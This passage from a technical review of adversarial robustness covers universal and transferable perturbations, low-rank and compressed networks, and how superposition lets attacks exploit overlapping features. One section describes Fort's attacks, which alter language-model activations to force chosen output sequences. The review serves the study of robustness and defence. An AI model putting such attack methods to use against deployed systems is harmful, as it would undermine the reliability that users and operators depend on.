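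To find out why this works, they computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many photographs. Each perturbation gives the normal of the decision boundary near that photograph. Most of these normals lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images, whereas unrelated normals would have spread evenly over many more dimensions.

The researchers then drew a random perturbation from the span of the 100 most important directions and tested it on photographs they had not used to find those directions. All the perturbations in the table have an l2 length of 2,000, compared with 50,000 for a typical photograph.

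| Perturbation | Photographs on which it fooled the network |
|---|---|
| Random, from the whole input space | 10% |
| Random, from the 100-dimensional subspace | 38% |
| Universal perturbation | 85% |

They estimate that a random perturbation would have to be about 20,000 long to fool the network on most photographs. A perturbation along the normal to the decision boundary can be shorter by a factor of √d, or almost 400, so the smallest perturbation for a single photograph is only about 50 long. A universal perturbation is about 40 times longer than that because a single direction has to work for nearly all images.

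The curvature of the decision boundary also contributes. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) reports that the boundary curves around the images along many of the shared directions. A step in one of these directions can therefore start parallel to the boundary and soon cross it.

The shared directions are hard to remove by training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained one network on images with universal perturbations added, and a newly computed perturbation fooled it on 76% of photographs, down from 94%. When they repeated the procedure, the figure rose to 80%.

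### Directions shared between networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, so an attacker can develop them on a substitute network. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) investigated how many independent adversarial directions two networks share. For each MNIST digit, they looked for as many mutually orthogonal perturbations as possible that had an l2 length of at most 5 and fooled the first network. They then tested them on the second.

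| | Fool the first network | Also fool the second |
|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 44 | 25 |
| Two convolutional networks | 15 | 2 |

These are averages per digit. The figure of about 25 in the paper's abstract comes from the fully connected pair. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, shared far fewer directions.

The counts also depend on the budget. Suppose the boundary is flat and the budget is m times the smallest successful perturbation. A direction then works only if its cosine with the normal is at least 1/m. For orthogonal directions, the squares of these cosines sum to at most 1, so at most m² directions can work. An attacker with a budget 6.6 times the minimum would have about 44, and doubling the budget would give four times as many. "The dimension of the adversarial subspace" in this sense measures the budget relative to the distance to the boundary,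 and it can be large even when the boundary has a single normal.

To explain why directions transfer, Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance from each image to different models' decision boundaries. In most cases the boundaries of two models were closer to each other than either was to the image, even in random directions, so a perturbation that goes slightly past one boundary usually crosses the other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) instead attributes similarities between attacks on separately trained networks to features that overlap in the same ways.

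### Controlling many outputs at once

Another argument based on dimension compares how many numbers an attacker controls with how many outputs they want to dictate. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested it on language models, where both can be varied. These models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turn each input token into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called its activations. Fort altered the activations of the first *a* tokens to make the model continue with a particular sequence of random tokens.

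The longest sequence that the attack could force half of the time was proportional to a. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, controlling the activations of one token was enough to dictate about 120 output tokens. If the attacker controlled only a fraction f of the activations, or needed one perturbation to work for n different texts at once, the length followed the rule

t = κfa/n,

where κ is a constant for each model. The last part builds on Fort's earlier paper *Multi-attacks* (2023), which showed that one perturbation can send many images to many different chosen classes, and more of them at higher resolution.

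Fort then compared inputs and outputs in bits. In the smallest model of the Pythia family, one token has 512 activations of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. By controlling them, an attacker can fix about 24 output tokens of 15.6 bits each, or 378 bits, which is a ratio of about 22 input bits to each output bit. Across the five Pythia models the ratio was between 15 and 25, though they differ in size by a factor of 40. In three models from other families it was between 27 and 49. For replacing whole tokens, a far weaker attack, it was about 8 in the smallest Pythia model. Fort takes the rough agreement as evidence that adversarial examples arise because inputs have many more dimensions than outputs.

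The experiments set no limit on the size of the perturbation, however, and Fort leaves limited ones to future work. Without a limit, an attacker can defeat even a perfectly robust image classifier by swapping the picture for another. The law describes how many outputs a given number of free values can control, but not how small the change can be. A mismatch between the number of inputs and the number of outputs also can't explain why some image classifiers are more robust than others. All 18 of the CIFAR-10 networks have 3,072 inputs and ten classes, yet their robust accuracy ranges from zero to over 70%.

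## Does a low-rank representation protect a network?

If an attacker can exploit thousands of input directions, an obvious defence is to remove most of them. A projection keeps the part of an input that lies along r chosen directions and discards the rest. A classifier that receives only the projected input is unaffected by changes in the discarded directions, so leftover weights and tilted boundaries there no longer make it vulnerable. Engineers can also project the features inside a network.

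Rank is the number of independent directions in a layer's features or in its weight matrix. Low-rank weights restrict a layer's weighted sums to a few dimensions, but features can have a low effective dimension even when the weights have full rank.

### Few directions are not always insensitive ones

An attacker who knows about the projection can confine the perturbation to the directions it keeps. This takes no extra effort, because the classifier's gradient already lies in those directions. The attack's effectiveness depends on which directions the projection keeps.

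Suppose a classifier measures its input x along a direction u with l2 norm 1, which gives the value u·x. As in the linear argument, an l-infinity change of size ε can move this value by up to ε times the l1 norm of u, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The l1 norm is 1 if u picks out a single pixel value and √d if u spreads evenly over all d of them. An l2 change of size ε can move u·x by at most ε, and this limit is the same for every direction u.

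Keeping few directions helps only if the attacker can't move the readings along them far compared with the gap between classes. Overall brightness is the most exposed direction, but if two classes differ by 0.2 in average pixel value, a change of 8/255 (about 0.03) per pixel cannot close the gap. A single pixel is the least exposed direction, but a network that reads only that pixel is not protected if the classes barely differ there.

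### Searching for a robust subspace

Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, turn this condition into a search problem. They measure the sensitivity of a subspace by κ, the largest l1 norm of any unit vector in it. An l-infinity perturbation of size ε can move the projected input by an l2 distance of up to κε, and some perturbation reaches that limit at every input. They search for r directions that preserve as much of the data as possible while keeping κ below a chosen value.

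Dimension matters here because κ is always at least √r. Across all perturbations that change every coordinate by +1 or −1, the squared length of the projection averages r, so at least one projection has a length of √r or more. A subspace with many dimensions is therefore always sensitive in this sense, but one with few dimensions can be too. In 1,024 dimensions, where κ can be at most 32, a single random direction has a κ of about 25.5, which is the l1 norm of its unit vector.

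Well-chosen directions can do better. For each colour channel of the CIFAR-10 images, which has 1,024 values, Awasthi and colleagues found a 200-dimensional subspace that captures over 99% of the signal, with κ between 19 and 21. The lowest possible value for 200 dimensions is 14.1. But they first converted the images into frequency components, so the attacker's budget applies to each frequency, not each pixel. For changes to pixels, κ would have to be close to 32, because brightness accounts for much more than 1% of the signal in photographs. Any subspace that keeps 99% must therefore nearly contain the brightness direction, whose l1 norm is 32.

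Finding the best subspace is computationally intractable in general, but Awasthi and colleagues gave an efficient approximation. A projection matrix's eigenvalues are all 0 or 1. Their algorithm first allows any values in between, which makes the problem solvable, and then keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues. They write the limit on κ so that dropping a direction cannot violate it. If some r-dimensional subspace with sensitivity κ misses a share s of the data's squared length, the algorithm finds one with at most r dimensions that misses little more than 2s. Its sensitivity is at most a constant times κ, and the constant grows as the missed share approaches 2s.

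This guarantee covers only how well the subspace reproduces the data, so the projection could discard a faint detail that distinguishes two classes. A follow-up, *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020), searches for suitable projections with a heuristic that favours directions involving few coordinates, and uses these projections to extend robustness certificates from l2 to l-infinity changes.

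### Features from a graph of distances

Robust features can be built from the distances between data points instead of by linear projection, as Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) do in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*. They draw a graph with one node for each point and connect two nodes if their points are at most a distance T apart. They then assign a number to every node so that connected nodes get numbers as similar as possible, while the numbers average zero and their squares add up to 1. The solution is the second eigenvector of the graph's Laplacian matrix, and further eigenvectors supply more features.

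Suppose the data form two clusters, with points in the same cluster at most 4ε apart and points in different clusters at least 10ε apart. With T = 6ε, the graph has two separate pieces, and the feature has one value on each. If an attacker moves every point by ε, distances change by at most 2ε, so the pieces stay separate and the feature does not change.

For less tidy data, Garg and colleagues proved that the list of feature values changes, apart from a possible reversal of sign, by at most

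2√2 × √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) ÷ (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)).

λ₂ and λ₃ are the second- and third-smallest eigenvalues of the Laplacian, and the plus and minus signs mean that the threshold T is raised or lowered by 2ε. The feature is robust if this change in T hardly alters λ₂ and if λ₃ is well above λ₂. They also proved a partial converse. If some function that varies across the data is robust, then a spectral feature is robust to changes a sixth as large, with a loss that depends on the graph. They consider this result mainly theoretical, because useful numbers would require an extremely large data set.

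The method solves the two concentric spheres task, on which the ordinary networks of Gilmer and colleagues failed. In very high dimensions, nearly all pairs of random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart. With an outer radius of 1.3, pairs that include an outer point are at least 1.64 apart. A threshold of 1.49 therefore connects all the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated, and moving a point by 0.0375 doesn't change this. Concentration of measure helps robustness here because it makes the distances so uniform. The guarantee needs very many dimensions, since even in 500, distances between inner points vary by about 0.03, which is too much for such a narrow margin.

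On MNIST, Garg and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 20 spectral features, and it outperformed a small adversarially trained network under larger perturbations. But gradients through the graph took too much computation to calculate, so they tested both models on perturbations made for the adversarially trained network. This favours the spectral features, and the researchers warn that a stronger attack might do more damage.

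They also compared their bound with how well adversarially trained networks performed on all 45 pairs of digits. Pairs with a worse bound tended to have more errors under attack, with a correlation of 0.52 after they removed one outlier. The geometry of the data therefore seems to predict some of the difficulty, even for networks that don't use these features.

### Training a network to have low-rank features

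*Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2018) reduces the dimension of features during training. The researchers attach an extra matrix of limited rank to a layer and penalise the network when this matrix fails to reproduce the layer's activations. This penalty is small only when the activations lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A second penalty keeps the activations from shrinking to zero, which would also make the first penalty small. The researchers discard the matrix after training.

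They trained ResNets, a standard family of image networks, on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy under 20-step l-infinity attacks. The low-rank ResNet-50 has the penalty on one layer, and the low-rank ResNet-18 has it on two.

| | 8/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, direct attack | 31.0% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| Low-rank ResNet-50, direct attack | 78.5% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
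| Low-rank ResNet-50, attack made on an ordinary network | 56.8% | 28.0% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18, direct attack | 26.7% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Low-rank ResNet-18, direct attack | 37.6% | 25.7% | 23.6% |

The low-rank ResNet-50's robust accuracy at 16/255 is at most 28.0%, not the 77.0% measured under direct attack, because an attacker with full access to the network could also use perturbations made on the ordinary ResNet-50. A direct attack that does less damage than a transferred one is a sign of gradient masking, in which the gradient stops pointing to the perturbations that work. Sanyal and colleagues included transferred attacks because they were worried about this. Their direct attack was also weak in general, since it left the ordinary ResNet-50 with 31% accuracy at 8/255, where stronger attacks usually reduce the accuracy of such networks to zero.

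The smaller gain for ResNet-18 is more believable because the direct attack was the stronger one there, but it is doubtful that the lower dimension caused it. The ordinary network was fragile even though its features in the last layer before the output already had an effective dimension of only about 10. The researchers also built a network with an explicit bottleneck, a layer that cannot pass on more than the permitted number of dimensions. It was no more robust than an ordinary network and sometimes less. They suggest that the bottleneck blocks useful gradients early in training. Whatever the reason, the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network half of the time differed by about a factor of two between networks with the same limit on rank.

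### Compressed weights stretch some directions more

Low-rank weights can make a network more fragile. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose weights are easy to compress. With neuron compressibility, a few neurons in each layer have most of the weight, so engineers can delete the others. With spectral compressibility, a few singular values dominate each weight matrix, so a low-rank matrix can replace it. The singular values are the factors by which a layer stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm, which limits how much the layer can amplify an l2 perturbation.

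The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and it measures the overall size of the weights. If a layer has a Frobenius norm of 1 and 100 equal singular values, each is 0.1, so the layer multiplies the size of any perturbation by at most 0.1. If a layer with the same norm has only one nonzero singular value, that value is 1, and a perturbation in the corresponding direction comes out ten times as large as it would from the first layer. Neuron compressibility has a similar effect on l-infinity perturbations, because the neuron with the largest sum of absolute weights determines how much they can grow.

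Barsbey and colleagues proved that the spectral norm is at most

(1 − s)/(1 − β) × √h/k × F,

where h is the width of the layer, F is the Frobenius norm and k is the number of dominant singular values. The share of the total that lies outside those k values is s, and β measures how far the smallest of them falls below the largest. For 100 equal values in a layer of width 100, the formula gives the correct 0.1. For a single value it gives 10, although the spectral norm can't exceed F, which is 1. An upper bound this loose cannot show that compression does harm. Their lower bound is better evidence. When s is zero, it says that the spectral norm is at least F/√k, which is exact in both cases.

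The argument depends on F staying the same. Deleting the smaller singular values of a trained layer lowers F but leaves the largest value unchanged, so the layer doesn't amplify any perturbation more than before. Compression becomes a risk when training strengthens the remaining directions. The amplification must also carry through several layers. If the next layer filters out the direction that one layer amplifies, the perturbation disappears. The full bound for a network therefore includes terms for how well the layers' amplified directions align. In small MNIST networks, the bound was about ten times too high, but it had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured increase in loss under attack.

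Barsbey and colleagues tested the effect on larger models by fine-tuning two pretrained image transformers with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer neurons. They limited the attacks to an l-infinity budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, because the models had no adversarial training.

| Strength of penalty | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean | ViT, robust | Swin on SVHN, clean | Swin, robust |
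|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are the clearest, because clean accuracy hardly changed while robust accuracy fell by more than three quarters. Mild compression did little harm to either model.

Adversarial training at 8/255 raised robust accuracy overall, but greater compressibility still reduced it by about the same proportion as before. In one test, the researchers adversarially trained two networks, one with the penalty, and then deleted more and more of their filters, the equivalent of neurons in a convolutional network. The compressible network never reached the robust accuracy that the other had before any deletions, but it lost less accuracy as more filters were deleted. Training for compressibility can therefore still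 be the better choice for a network that has to be small.

The attacks matched this explanation. In a small CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, perturbations for different images used all of the first 20 singular directions, whereas in a compressible network they concentrated on a few. Larger weights made networks easier to fool one image at a time, but only compressibility also made them vulnerable to a single perturbation applied to many images. Compressibility may therefore be one source of the shared directions that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found.

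### Controlling the singular values

One can measure whether low-rank training strengthens the remaining directions. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) tracked each layer's condition number, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest non-zero one. In a small MNIST network, the condition number rose moderately with ordinary training but exploded under three low-rank methods that removed 80% of the weights. They attribute this to singular values growing to compensate for the missing parameters.

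Their remedy, CondLR, stores each weight matrix as a product of three factors, with all the singular values in a small r by r matrix. After every training step, it calculates the root mean square of these values and moves any value outside a narrow band around that mean to the nearest edge of the band. The table shows results for VGG16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 0.006.

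| | Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Full rank, condition number 1 | 0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |
| Low rank, no control | 50% | 90.0% | 38.6% |
| CondLR, condition number up to 1.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| CondLR, condition number 1 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| Low rank, no control | 80% | 88.1% | 32.3% |
| CondLR, condition number up to 1.1 | 80% | 90.6% | 37.6% |
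| CondLR, condition number 1 | 80% | 90.5% | 42.4% |

At each level of compression, controlling the condition number improved robust accuracy. The condition number does not seem to be the whole explanation, because a perfect one gave no benefit at full rank, and the better of the two CondLR settings changed with the level of compression. It is also a ratio, so it stays the same if all the singular values grow together, even though perturbations then grow too. The test was easy, because the attack took a single step and its budget was about a fifth of the usual 8/255. Barsbey and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Feng and colleagues that agrees on the main point, finding that moderate sparsity can help robustness but too much raises the condition number and makes networks fragile again.

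### When lower rank helps and when it harms

A linear classifier with 100 inputs can show both effects. Suppose first that the two classes are at +0.5 and −0.5 along one input and that the other 99 inputs are always zero. If the trained classifier weights all 100 inputs equally, an l2 change of 0.05 is enough to fool it. Projecting onto the one useful input raises the required change to 0.5.

Now suppose the classes sit at +0.05 and −0.05 along every input. The same equal weights are now the best possible, and fooling the classifier takes an l2 change of 0.5. Projecting onto one input lowers this to 0.05. Multiplying the remaining input by ten would restore the original distance between the classes, but would also multiply the attacker's change by ten. The final rank is 1 in both cases, so rank alone doesn't determine whether the projection helps.

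The effect of the projection also depends on the norm. For l-infinity changes, the projection raises the required change from 0.005 to 0.5 in the first case and leaves it at 0.05 in the second. Discarding inputs is therefore a safer defence against l-infinity attacks than against l2 attacks, provided that the remaining directions involve few inputs. Searching for a small κ favours such directions.

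In trained networks, both effects can occur at once. Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that compression may close off directions away from the data while making others more sensitive. A comparison by Sanyal and colleagues suggests that how much a network stretches its inputs matters more than how many weights it has. Their ResNet-50 had 31.0% accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255. Deleting individual weights lowered this to 14.5%, while limiting the spectral norm of the layers instead raised it to 43.8%. The attack was too weak to establish how robust any of these networks are, but the ranking agrees with the theory. Lower rank is most likely to help when it removes directions that carry no information about the class and the layers do not amplify the remaining directions to compensate.

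## Does packing many features into few dimensions create weaknesses?

A layer with low rank has few independent directions, but it may need to represent far more features. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. The directions for the classes cannot all be perpendicular, because a 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this and suggested that attackers can exploit the overlaps.

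### How features interfere

Suppose that each feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and an activation aᵢ, which measures how strongly the feature is present. The layer's output is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its activation. The next layer reads feature j by measuring this sum along vⱼ, which gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every i other than j.

The first term is the feature's own activation. The remaining terms are interference, each being another feature's activation multiplied by that feature's overlap with feature j. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, so a layer can hold many features that barely interfere with one another.

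On ordinary inputs, interference stays small if the features are sparse, meaning that most are inactive most of the time. The network can remove the remaining interference by subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero. An attacker can activate many features slightly at once, a combination that natural data rarely produce.

With an l-infinity budget of 0.05 on the activations, raising the target feature alone increases its reading by 0.05. If fifty other features each overlap the target by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.05 adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.25 to the target's reading, five times as much.

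This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues with overlaps as the weights, and the norm matters just as much. With an l2 budget of 0.05, the attacker must divide the budget among 51 features. The best attack then raises the reading by 0.05 × √1.5, or about 0.061, only 22% more than changing the target feature alone. The example also assumes that the attacker can change each feature separately. In an image, the attacker can change only pixels, so the damage depends on which features a small change in the pixels can affect.

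### Evidence from small networks

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the most important ones, one for each dimension, and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, the networks used superposition, representing more features than they had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues then attacked the networks with l2 perturbations of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse data even with unlimited data. They were hesitant to say how much of this applies to real networks.

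Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a synthetic classification task. Each input is a list of numbers divided into k blocks, one per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network has two linear layers. The first compresses the input to m numbers, and the second computes a score for each class. Because an explicit rule determines the correct class, the researchers could recompute it after every attack and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

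The best l2 attack for turning class A into class B again points along the difference between the gradients of the two class scores. This difference is Wᵀ(w_B − w_A), where W is the first layer's weight matrix and w_A and w_B are the directions along which the second layer reads the two classes. In the trained networks, the first layer wrote the evidence for each class in nearly the same direction as the second layer read it. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for a third class C in proportion to w_C·(w_B − w_A). If w_C is perpendicular to both w_A and w_B, C's evidence doesn't change. Otherwise, the attack usually changes it to help turn A into B.

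Gradient-based attacks matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weak evidence for superposition, because the formula gives the best attack on any linear network, whether or not its features overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

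Changing the amount of overlap is a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples because any change that altered the prediction also altered the correct class. The table shows robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.2 as the number of classes grows.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
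|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Even with one class per dimension, the scores are below 100%, presumably because ordinary mistakes and perturbations that change the correct class also lower them. Adding classes makes the task harder in other ways, but that cannot explain the whole pattern, because robust accuracy is 11.1% with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2% with 10 classes in 5 dimensions.

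In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then left that class's evidence unchanged, as the formula predicts.

They also show that the effect of superposition depends on more than rank. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and class 3 has either (1, 1)/√2 or (1, −1)/√2. The rank is 2 in both cases. In the first case, class 3's evidence doesn't help an attack that turns class 1 into class 2. In the second case it does help, and the same l2 budget shifts the scores 1.41 times as far.

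### Why attacks transfer between networks

If two networks arrange their features in the same way, apart from a rotation, they have the same overlaps between features and the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether this could explain why attacks transfer between networks. They trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. The inputs were independent in the first kind and active in pairs in the second. In the third, the classes formed a ring and neighbouring classes tended to be active together.

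Training favors arrangements that limit interference between features that often occur together, so correlations in the data restrict how networks can arrange their features. For six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between two networks' arrangements averaged 0.18 with independent inputs, 0.47 with inputs correlated in pairs and 0.92 with inputs correlated in a ring. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 33% to 98% across the same three cases.

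The experiment cannot show whether attacks transfer because the networks share a geometry or, more simply, because they compute similar functions. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that two networks that compute the same function are vulnerable to exactly the same input perturbations, however different their internal representations are. In the synthetic task, the table of overlaps between classes almost completely determines a network's function, so networks with similar geometry also compute similar functions.

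Gupta and colleagues also trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations added to the pixels transferred well between networks, while perturbations added to one network's activations rarely worked in another. The networks evidently used different internal coordinates, but they could still share a geometry, because rotating a representation changes its coordinates without changing the overlaps between features.

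### Overlapping classes in image classifiers

To see whether attacks on image classifiers exploit overlaps, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they used the gradients to estimate how the pixel changes affected each class score. They then used the last layer's weights alone to calculate each class's overlap with the direction from the old class to the new one. They correlated the two measures across all classes except the old and new ones, which would have inflated the correlation. A high correlation means that the attack's side effects on other classes follow the overlaps.

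One attack that made the network mistake a truck for a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The table gives the averages for CIFAR-10.

| Dimensions before the output | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of overlap between classes | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between the two lists | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clean accuracy | 58.7% | 79.0% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
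| Robust accuracy at 2/255 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The robust accuracies come from a separate evaluation, in which clean accuracy was within about a point of the figures shown.

Part of the trend in the correlation comes from how the researchers measured it. Each class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the narrow layer, so an attack can change the ten scores only by shifting those numbers. In two dimensions, with ten class directions evenly spaced around a circle, the correlation is roughly the cosine of the angle between this shift and the direction from the old class to the new one. A shift that favours the new class makes an angle of less than 90 degrees, and random angles in that range would give an average correlation of about 0.64. In ten dimensions, the ten class directions can be as far apart as possible, with an overlap of −1/9 between every pair. The second list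 then has the same value for all eight remaining classes, so it can't predict any differences between them. The measured overlaps of 0.61 and 0.12 are close to the values for these two ideal arrangements.

The correlation also describes the structure of successful attacks and does not measure how often attacks succeed. Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions removed most of the overlap but raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, while clean accuracy rose by about 30. Of the images that the network originally classified correctly, about 20% were still classified correctly under attack with 2 dimensions and about 15% with 10. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose along with clean accuracy while robust accuracy stayed nearly flat. But the small gain in robust accuracy also suggests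 that something other than overlap between the classes makes the wide network fragile.

The narrow networks' lower clean accuracy does not seem to cause the pattern in the attacks. In a repeat of the experiment with ResNet-50, clean accuracy was 94.5% with 2 dimensions and 97.2% with 10, and the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

A network can also develop a bottleneck without a narrow layer. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions before the output and raised the weight decay, the penalty on large weights, from 0.1 to 2.0. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay may therefore help robustness by shrinking leftover weights but also harm it by pushing features into fewer dimensions, where they overlap more. The correlations alone do not show which effect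 is larger.

Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so interference may matter most in networks that have too few dimensions for their features.

### Changing superposition and robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, arguing that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested the link in both directions, using the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues with 100 features in 20 dimensions.

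Gorton and Lewis first changed the amount of superposition by making the features more or less sparse. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one kind of attack. Changing sparsity also changes the test data, but they argue that this should weaken the trend, because sparser inputs leave fewer active neurons for an attack to work through.

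Vulnerability depended on the arrangement of the features as well as their number. In one clear exception to the trend, it dropped when the network arranged its features in pairs with opposite directions. A likely reason is that each feature then interferes with only one other. Activating one member of a pair also pushes the other's reading below zero, and the network sets negative readings to zero.

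Gorton and Lewis then changed the networks' robustness by training them on an equal mix of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension, and in one comparison the average interference was about half that in the ordinary network. Many of them were also more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so adversarial training probably improves robustness in some other way too. Elhage and colleagues had earlier tried to remove superposition completely with adversarial training, but it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

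Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained similar networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested. The largest weak feature had a value of 0.2. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, which works out to about 1 or more, so the attacker could erase or imitate any weak feature. The weak features were therefore of little use to the network. The result shows one way adversarial training can reduce superposition, but the experiment made the weak features very easy to overwhelm.

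### An indirect measure for real networks

Researchers can't count the features in a real network because nobody knows the full list. Gorton and Lewis instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a large learned set. They reasoned that superposition makes the activations harder to rebuild, because more features are active at once and their directions are harder to tell apart.

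Gorton and Lewis applied the method to ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, either without adversarial training or with adversarial training at l2 budgets of 1, 3 or 5. For the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as evidence of less superposition and say they know of no other change that could have the same effect.

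A lower effective dimension could also produce this result. If all of a layer's activations lay in an eight-dimensional subspace, an autoencoder could rebuild them perfectly from eight directions, whether or not the features overlapped. The experiment does not distinguish a lower dimension from reduced superposition. Shi and colleagues also conclude that untested alternative explanations limit what can be inferred about interference from the reconstruction error.

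Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active. In the last group of layers, a strong multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a single-step attack hardly changed it. These results fit the idea that strong attacks work by activating many interfering features. However, an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might also use more directions to rebuild any unfamiliar activations, whether or not an attack caused them.

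No one has directly changed superposition in a real network, while keeping everything else fixed, to measure the effect on robustness. Gorton and Lewis say that no method for doing this exists yet. The narrow layers used by Stevinson and colleagues come closest, but they control only the overlap between the final classes, so the many features in earlier layers can still interfere with each other.

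### More dimensions for each feature

If interference is the weakness, the number of dimensions per feature matters. Widening a layer or representing fewer features raises this number. In the synthetic task, adding dimensions worked very well. In the toy networks, adversarial training reduced the number of features. In real networks, it may reduce or increase the number of features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can raise the estimated number of features when a network has capacity to spare.

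This argument conflicts with the simple rule that robust networks need low-dimensional features. Reducing the dimension can help if the network drops features that an attacker could exploit. If the network keeps the same features in fewer dimensions, their directions overlap more, and adding dimensions would make it easier to defend.

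## Do robust networks use more feature dimensions or fewer?

If interference between features makes a network fragile, a robust network should either give its features more dimensions or drop some features. Most robust networks come from adversarial training, so researchers have studied how it changes the features. In this section, "dimension" mostly means the effective dimension of a layer's activations, which is the number of principal components needed to capture 95% or 99% of the variance.

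### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make the loss L small on average over the training images. Adversarial training searches for weights that keep the loss small under the worst perturbation within the budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ is the network, x is an image, y is its label and δ is the perturbation. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network to approximately solve the inner maximisation, then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images.

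The usual attack is projected gradient descent, which in this case climbs the loss instead of descending it. One step is

new x = Π[ x + α × sign(gradient of L with respect to x) ],

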